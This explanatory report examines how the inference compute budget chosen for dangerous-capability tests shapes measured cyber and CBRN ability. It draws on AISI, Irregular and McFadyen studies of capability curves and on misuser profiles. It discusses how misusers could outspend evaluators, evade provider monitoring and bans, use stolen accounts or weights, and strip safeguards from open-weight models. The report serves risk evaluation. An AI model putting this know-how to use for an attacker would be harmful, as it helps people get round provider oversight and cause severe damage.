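# How much inference compute tests for dangerous AI capabilities should assume

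## Why a test of dangerous capability has to assume a budget

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or producing a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run them, usually before a model's release, and developers use the results to decide how strong the model's safeguards need to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for making these decisions, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Testers have to limit how much computation the model can use, and its score can depend heavily on that limit. Someone who later tries to misuse the model could use more computation than the test allowed.

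### Models, tokens and agents

Developers first train a model, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Inference is the use of the model after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a travel plan: the model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary. The computation this takes is called inference compute. Models handle text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and a page of English contains several hundred. For any one model, inference compute grows with the number of tokens read and written, so evaluators often count it in tokens.

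A model can give a better answer when it uses more inference compute. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that replies at once wrongly proposes a sugar cube. A reasoning system, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, uses more tokens but finds the right answer by checking a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against each line of the riddle.

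A model on its own only returns text. To make it an agent, a programmer wraps it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. If the agent's task is to find a flaw in a server, for example, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command, and so on for hundreds of turns. Because the model usually rereads much of its history at every turn, a long run can use millions of tokens, most of them input.

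Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. It includes the choice of prompts, tools and scaffold, and it often takes compute. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a note from October 2024 in which the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (drawing N answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the models' abilities was low. Both techniques increase the number of tokens used, best-of-N by a factor of N, so a tester who leaves them out has also chosen a smaller budget.

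### Tests, trials and thresholds

The clearest examples of dangerous capability evaluations come from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, it has to carry out a multi-step attack. One range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The security company Irregular tests models in conditions closer to real ones. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so success may require discovering a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

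Uplift trials instead compare how well people do a task with a model and without it, typically against a baseline of ordinary internet access. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out a design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in which both groups draw up attack plans, and subject experts grade the plans and compare the groups. Such a trial can miss capabilities that an agent test would catch. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which lays out how a developer might argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks, points out that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent on top of the model, and that the agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

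Developers and regulators use both kinds of result to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of hazardous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the procedure. The developer defines a capability level at which misuse could occur, maps it to a score on a set of tests, and treats a model that scores lower as needing no special mitigation.

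Under OpenAI's policy, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach this level. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first to reach the Critical level.

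Neither condition for Critical includes a number of tokens, a sum of money or a length of time. The same is true of a CBRN threshold that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes from a developer's policy. To meet that threshold, a model must give a non-expert "material uplift" towards reliably producing and deploying a weapon. Anyone who tests a model against wording like this has to choose the budget themselves.

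### The forms a budget takes

Agent tests most commonly limit tokens, though testers do not all count the same ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, while other limits cover only output. Some testers cap turns; Irregular allowed 1,000 per run in joint work with AISI. Others cap clock time or spending, or combine several limits. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) had 10 hours and 5 million tokens. A budget may also include a number of attempts. In a comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five tries at a task with up to 2.5 million tokens per try, or 12.5 million in all. In an uplift trial, the main limit may be the participants' time, because a person who has the model for one afternoon can ask only so many questions and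 check only so many answers, however much text the model could produce.

These units do not convert at fixed rates. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) lists one small model, GPT-5.4 Mini, at \$0.75 per million input tokens and \$4.50 per million output tokens. A run of a million tokens therefore costs about \$1.13 if nine tenths of them are input, and about \$4.13 if nine tenths are output, yet both runs count the same toward a plain token cap. *Agent in a Bottle* corrects for this by weighting tokens. An output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and an input token stored from an earlier call counts a tenth as much. Turns are harder to convert, since one turn may hold a single command or pages of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues had to use their own runs to put published limits on a common scale, estimating that a cap of 250 turns on one software benchmark came to as much as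 16 million tokens. Clock time also depends on server speed.

### Serial and parallel spending

Two testers with the same number of tokens can use them differently. Serial use puts the whole budget into one long attempt, in which the agent can explore, notice a mistake and recover from it. Parallel use divides the budget among separate shorter attempts, in the hope that one succeeds. A twenty-hour attack on a network needs a long attempt, because an attempt that ends after the opening steps achieves nothing, however often the agent repeats it. Many short attempts may work better for a task that depends on one lucky idea.

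If parallel attempts at a task each succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5% and 25 attempts, that chance is 72%. But the formula applies to a single task, and evaluators usually report an average over many. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest also scores 5%, and its score stays at 5% even with 25 attempts at each task. An evaluator cannot tell from the average alone which situation holds. A successful attempt is also no help to someone who cannot tell it from the failures, a difficulty that matters far more in some fields than in others.

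### One model, two verdicts

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. The figures are illustrative, not results for a particular model. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model's success rate on these tasks reaches 20%. A team that stops every run at 2 million tokens reports 5%, and the model is released with ordinary safeguards. A team that tests the same model on the same tasks but allows 50 million tokens reports 30% and calls for stronger safeguards.

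AISI found that on its own cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four and a half doublings. If the imaginary model follows the same pattern, it gains about 5.4 points with each doubling and crosses 20%, where the verdict changes, at around 14 million tokens. A tester who picked 10 million as a round number would clear the model, but one who picked 20 million would not.

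The larger budget is also affordable. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about \$10 on average, and all cost less than \$60. Such testing is expensive because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and repeats, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

Whether the first team made a mistake depends on what the developer meant by the 20% threshold. If it applied to a 2-million-token run, the model is below the threshold and the team was right. If it applied to any amount an attacker might spend, the team stopped too early. A threshold that specifies a success rate but no budget doesn't show which the developer meant.

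### What the model can do, what a misuser could get, and what evaluators saw

Much confusion over test results comes from treating three questions as one: what the model can do, what a given misuser could get from it, and what the evaluators observed.

Only the results that evaluators observed can be checked directly, and a careful statement of them includes the test conditions. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's testing setup, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's own suite. AISI adds that results under this token limit understate what leading models can do.

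A model may be able to do more than a developer's evaluation shows. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats such an evaluation as a lower bound, since an outsider with more compute or a better scaffold may get further. The gap can be wide. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which results on certain agent tasks depended more on how testers elicited the model's ability than on which version of the model they tested. A genuine success therefore proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the run was too short.

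How much a misuser could get from a model depends on who the misuser is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that assessments routinely fail to describe this person, and proposes six attributes to specify in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A misuser may get more from the model than the evaluators did because, as Shah and colleagues warn, a bad actor may put in much more effort. A misuser may also get less. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, the testers told the model whether it had succeeded, and a misuser may not have that feedback. So the imaginary model's 5% at 2 million tokens does not show that it "cannot" carry out the attacks, and its 30% at 50 million does not show that an amateur with a chat subscription could.

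Evaluators and developers disagree about which of these questions a danger assessment should answer, and therefore how much compute it should use. Some would match the effort to the attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests that limited elicitation may be enough where the feared attacker is unsophisticated, and reserves the most thorough search for more capable ones. On this view, if a threshold was written to cover amateurs, a danger that appears only after enormous spending tells us little about the risk it addresses. Others think a test should raise the budget until success stops rising, because a widely released model reaches misusers whom nobody profiled, the price of a token tends to fall, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published for download. But success may keep rising past any budget a tester can afford, and a standard with no ceiling could count a model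 as dangerous because of results that would require more spending than any misuser would undertake. The disagreement is partly about how cautious to be, but much of it is factual: how steeply success rises with spending, what misusers can actually spend, and whether they would recognise a working result.

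## How measured capability changes with the budget

A model's capability curve plots its success rate against its inference budget. The imaginary model's scores of 5% with a small budget and 30% with a large one are two points on the same curve. How much the choice of budget matters depends on the curve's shape. On some kinds of task the success rate is still rising at 50 million tokens, while on others it levels off after a few thousand.

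### How evaluators draw the curve

Evaluators can draw a whole curve from runs with a single high cap. For each run *i*, McFadyen and colleagues record the final score *s*ᵢ, which on most tasks is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. They also record *κ*ᵢ, the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

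*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve *S*(*t*) is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all the runs. Suppose a model makes five runs at a task with a cap of 50 million tokens. It succeeds after 1 million tokens in one run, 4 million in another and 30 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The curve stands at 20% from 1 million tokens, 40% from 4 million and 60% from 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would report 40%.

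A curve built this way cannot fall, because a run that has succeeded by 4 million tokens has also succeeded by 40 million. Sampling error aside, the score at the cap is therefore a lower bound on the model's score in the same set-up with more tokens. If the curve is still rising at the cap, more tokens would probably raise the score. The method also counts a model's best answer even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

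METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, points out that one long run can stand in for several shorter ones at the low-budget end of the curve only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on the budget it expects. An agent that expects 2 million tokens may choose a quicker plan than one that expects 50 million.

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

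*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

This gives the growth at the cap in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth below 1 point weak. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the curve counts as flat if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. That is a strict test, and how strict depends on the number of runs. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, so two new successes in the last doubling are enough for a curve to count as still rising. On a benchmark with only twelve tasks, one is enough. A flat curve can also come from a turn limit or a poorly designed scaffold, in which case it is weak evidence about the model.

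### The AISI and Irregular study

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to think modest budgets were enough. Many models lost track of their progress, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long runs, so extra tokens mostly added cost. In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true. Each ran models released before November 2025 and models released that month on a subset of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run so that the model can keep working once the full history no longer fits in its context window.

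Larger budgets raised success rates for both groups of models, but more for the newer ones, which benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times those typical in the field. Each doubling of AISI's budget added about the same number of percentage points, *b*, so the success rate *S* grows roughly logarithmically with the token budget *t*: *S*(*t*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *t*. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore adds as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. This pattern cannot continue indefinitely because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

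Models first solved about 8% of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. These late successes can matter more than the average in a danger assessment, because a capability threshold often concerns the hardest attacks a model can carry out.

Irregular proposes that evaluators also track the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest. That is sensible for estimating the average cost of an attack, but stopping there risks missing rare successes, and a misuser with one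 valuable target may accept a poor average return to get one.

AISI acknowledges that the study covers only cyber tasks and that it doesn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The samples were also too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more runs. However, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports a logarithmic pattern on simulated networks, with gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens.

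### Seven benchmarks

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues extended the question beyond cybersecurity. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. The team also reused AISI's results for ten models on capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and for five models on The Last Ones, with caps of up to 100 million. The newest model in the cyber data was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

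In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. A separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple, so their results are a conservative estimate of what more compute can achieve.

The table shows the average gain on each of the five main benchmarks when the budget rises from the largest testers usually allow to the cap in this study. Because the study raised some budgets far more than others, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

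| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
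| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The conversion matters for TerminalBench because its gain of 1.3 points came from a cap only about 1.4 times the usual budget, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains in the table are therefore small partly because software testers already allow large budgets. SWE-Bench Pro scores, by contrast, had nearly levelled off at 16 million tokens, though some models were still improving slightly at the cap.

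HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau. All six models stopped improving within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and a cap more than 600 times as high made almost no difference. The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large, but the spread between models is nearly as big as the average. The FrontierMath result also comes from only twelve tasks, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

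On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget are lower bounds. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

Some of the curves are also flat partly because most runs ended before reaching the token cap. On HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A higher cap would have changed little in those runs, though a scaffold that pushed the model to try something different might have changed more.

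### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel use of the budget. They either gave one run the whole budget or divided it equally among up to ten runs, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. At the token cap, ten runs beat one run on all five benchmarks. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, by 6 points on TerminalBench, and by about 3 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

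The two benchmarks with large gains consist of questions that the model answers without tools, so it loses little progress by starting over. In the other three, the model works inside a computer environment and has to make progress there before it can succeed. Splitting the budget raised scores once the budget reached about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but the threshold was about 5 million on TerminalBench, 9 million on FrontierMath and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below those thresholds, splitting the budget lowered the model's score.

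The large gains should be discounted somewhat. A run that ended because the model was repeating itself left much of its budget unspent, so ten fresh runs probably used more compute than the single run, even though the limits were equal. On HealthBench, the model grading the answers was also often wrong by a wide margin. McFadyen and colleagues argue that its errors cancel out because they were as often too generous as too harsh. That is true of an average, but a measure that needs only one success in ten runs is inflated by generous errors, so part of the 28-point gain may be grading noise. This is less of a concern for Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

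HealthBench's plateau therefore applies to longer runs, and may not apply to more runs.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can sit above an older one's because the newer model solves tasks that the older one never could, solves the same tasks more consistently, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens those successes take.

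Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points on the capture-the-flag tasks and 63 on FrontierMath, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks but did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

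Across the benchmarks, progress has come mainly from reach and reliability, as McFadyen and colleagues conclude, but efficiency gains matter more in cybersecurity than that summary suggests. Their estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on capture-the-flag tasks within reach, or about 40% as many on the 27 tasks that every model could solve. Efficiency has changed less consistently on long software projects. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

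The three kinds of progress have different consequences for a tester who uses the same budget for each new model. If newer models only became more efficient, their curves would shift towards smaller budgets, and a fixed budget would show more of what each new model could do. If they instead became able to do more of the tasks that take many tokens, a fixed budget would miss more of their capability with each generation. METR sees some reason to expect the second pattern, with new models improving most at large budgets, where they achieve results that earlier models could hardly have reached with any budget.

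### Whether newer models gain more from extra budget

The evidence for this claim is strongest in cybersecurity. The March 2026 study found that it held, and AISI later estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete was growing about 60% faster when measured with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this more directly. For each model, they measured the slope of the curve, meaning the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where success first passes 5% to the plateau or the cap. They then calculated the rank correlation between slope and release date, which is 1 if newer models always have steeper curves and 0 if there is no pattern. The correlation was 0.94 for the ten models on capture-the-flag tasks. It was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on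 Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

With six models, a correlation of 0.60 means the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 7% of the time. So the claim that newer models have steeper curves is well supported for cyber tasks and plausible for mathematics and command-line work, but these data give it little support elsewhere.

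Measured capability also depends on how the extra tokens are used. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from splitting the budget among several runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten runs than with one. Newer models have their advantage in long single runs, where they are better at building on earlier work.

A test that has become too easy can hide the gain from a larger budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. More budget can barely improve results on those tasks, so a flat curve there doesn't show whether it would help with harder attacks. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30%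 of tasks, depending on the suite. A developer with only a few hazardous tasks to test on could easily end up with some of those.

### Diminishing returns and software tasks

On a logarithmic curve, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that performance in long runs eventually falls below such a curve. The paper covers four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates their solutions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

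The agents' gains can be compared with those from best-of-N sampling, which draws many independent solutions and keeps the best. If one person draws ten times as many solutions as another, the odds are ten to one that the best solution is theirs. Ten-to-one odds equal a 400-point difference in rating, so best-of-N sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets every system was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase when the benchmarks were pooled. At that point, starting new runs would have been a better use of tokens than extending an old one, as long as someone could identify the best result.

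METR's results on software tasks more strongly challenge the idea that tests need very large budgets. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. In February 2026, it raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 to 32 million tokens, using Anthropic's own coding scaffold. In a preliminary measurement, the length of task the model could complete half the time barely changed (METR, 2026).

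Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, so the difference must come at least partly from the tasks, the scaffold or the way each group measured success.

But not all software tasks behave like METR's. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Its current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for \$251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The original programs are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training, but Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorisation does not explain most of the results.

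Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* helps to explain why scores on a suite of shorter software tasks can level off by 8 million tokens while a project that takes weeks needs hundreds of times as many. A larger task takes more tokens for the same reason that it takes a person more hours, so scores on a test with tasks of many sizes rise as the budget becomes large enough for each of them. When the size of the task is fixed, each further improvement in the success rate takes more additional compute than the last. A plateau on short tasks is therefore only weak evidence that a larger budget wouldn't help a model carry out a long attack.

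METR's researchers expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as they drew more attempts from each model. But joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that they never quite leveled off, even though single attempts typically do. Agents on RE-Bench can usually see their own scores, which makes it easy to keep the best attempt. According to the post, METR is still unsure how far scores can rise with more tokens.

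### From cyber and coding to biology and chemistry

None of these experiments tests whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. HealthBench is the closest in subject. If a biology test had the same flat curve, a small budget would be enough to show nearly everything the model could do. But McFadyen and colleagues cannot say why the curve is flat. The questions may depend on facts that a model either knows or doesn't, the grading may miss improvements in the answers, or the scaffold may not suit the task. The models also had no tools, whereas someone misusing a model could let it search the literature and run scientific software.

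Models also answered the questions in Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but a larger budget raised scores by about 12 points, so the HealthBench result may not generalise. McFadyen and colleagues think the subject matters less than whether a task gives the model a way to use more tokens productively, for example by searching, revising or checking its work. AISI likewise expects smaller gains where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

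If that is right, a larger budget would help with some parts of a weapons project more than others. Writing code to analyse biological data is much like the software tasks above, so extra tokens may help a good deal. Laboratory work depends on physical experiments that can take days, and extra tokens won't make them faster, though they might still improve the plan or help diagnose a failure. A test with only written questions could miss the gains in coding, while one with only computational tasks could overstate how much a larger budget would help in the laboratory. To learn how budget affects results on a particular biology test, a developer would have to run it at several budgets, with the tools a misuser is likely to have.

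## What misusers can spend, and how access to the model limits it

A capability curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens is only a concern if some misuser can spend that much on an attack. Money is the obvious limit, but a misuser may also run out of access to the model, of time before somebody notices, or of the skill to keep agents working productively. The usable budget *B* is roughly the smallest of these four limits. In tokens,

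*B* = min(*M*/*c*, *A*, *n* × *r* × *T*, *K*).

Here *M* is the money available for compute and *c* the price per token. *A* is the number of tokens the provider supplies before it cuts the misuser off. The third term is the number of agents running at once, *n*, times the tokens each uses per hour, *r*, times the hours available, *T*. *K* is the most tokens the misuser has the skill to use.

At \$1 per million tokens, someone with \$10,000 could buy 10 billion tokens. If they can run two agents for 100 hours, and each agent uses 5 million tokens an hour, they have time to use only 1 billion. If the provider closes their account after 200 million, their usable budget is 200 million tokens, and another \$10,000 would make no difference.

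In practice the limits affect one another. A misuser with money can hire skilled people, or pay for more agents at once so that the same work takes less time. Skill limits how many tokens a misuser can use, but also increases how much they can get from each one. The formula is therefore better for finding which limit binds than for calculating an exact budget.

### Four kinds of access

Most people use the leading models through a commercial service. The provider can monitor how customers use the model, limit how fast they use tokens, block some requests and close accounts. Access is cheap. Zhang lists Claude subscriptions at \$20 and \$100 a month in April 2026. Misusers are limited instead by how much hazardous work the provider lets through before it acts. Heavy use is probably harder to hide, since an agent that uses 50 million tokens to attack a network gives the provider far more to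 notice than a single question does.

A developer can also restrict a model to customers it has vetted. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic turns a misuser away, they can't spend any of their budget on Mythos 5.2. They can still buy tokens from Fable 5.2, but its safeguards may block hazardous output. The main exception is an insider at an approved organisation, who has already passed the check.

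Evaluators often test a version of a model that the public cannot use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run they completed. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so a public customer who spent the same number of tokens should not expect the same result.

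When someone uses stolen access, another person pays for the tokens, so the thief is limited less by money than by how long it takes the account's owner or the provider to notice. Someone who buys resold access does pay, but the provider can still close the account. Stealing the model's weights is far more serious, because the thief can then run the model without the provider.

Anyone can run a model whose weights the developer has published. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its safeguards. The remaining limits are the cost of the machines and the skill to run them. Zhang's scale of technical sophistication separates people who only type prompts into an existing interface from those who can run a model themselves, build automated workflows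 around it or alter its weights. But a misuser doesn't always need to host the model, because third parties can host it and sell access.

### How far open-weight models lag

A misuser who downloads a model can spend most freely, but the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. When AISI compared the two in July 2026, the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. A later model, GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

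Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the lag depends on the test. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI had reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, so by that measure the lag was about three months.

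But the best closed models completed the range in six or seven attempts out of ten. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and has to turn it into a working attack. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so a misuser can now repeat the attempts without Moonshot's permission.

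If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in closed models' abilities. Still, a developer that relies on account bans to keep misusers' budgets small should expect that protection to last months rather than years, even if its own model stays closed.

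### Putting numbers on misusers

Zhang's taxonomy divides misusers into tiers by money and time. The lowest money tier is below \$1,000 and the highest is above \$10 million, with boundaries between them at \$50,000 and \$1 million. The time tiers run from less than a day to more than six months.

The money tiers are based on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than \$50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about \$900,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, spent about \$69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang treats the top tier as preliminary because there are so few cases. All these sums had to cover people, equipment and materials, so they are better treated as upper limits on what similar attackers could spend on compute than as estimates of that spending.

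Developers' own policies are mostly vaguer. Zhang examined twelve and found undefined terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", and some policies describe no attacker at all. Magic, an AI coding company, gives the clearest description. Its 2024 policy covers a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and \$1 million in compute and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

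The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a similar figure, but for a different crime, the theft of model weights. The outside attacker that developers' security should keep out is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. The Code sets no inference budget for danger tests, in which developers should match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. A description by RAND, a research organisation, of a lone professional with a few weeks and up to \$10,000 also concerns weight theft.

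The table adds two example profiles that Zhang constructed. Its last column shows how many agent runs each budget would buy at \$10 a run, the average cost AISI reported for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Actor | People | Time | Money | Runs at \$10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radicalised graduate researcher (Zhang) | 1 | 1 to 6 months | Under \$1,000 | Under 100 |
| Lone professional (RAND) | 1 | A few weeks | Up to \$10,000 | Up to 1,000 |
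| Small criminal group (Zhang) | 5 | 1 day to 1 week | \$50,000 to \$1 million | 5,000 to 100,000 |
| Undergraduate-level attacker (Magic) | 1 | 3 months | \$1 million, all for compute | 100,000 |
| Outside attacker (EU Code) | About 10 | Several months | Up to €1 million | Roughly 100,000 |

Even the graduate researcher could pay for dozens of runs. But someone planning a biological attack also needs a laboratory to work in, which a larger token budget won't provide.

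### What a million dollars buys

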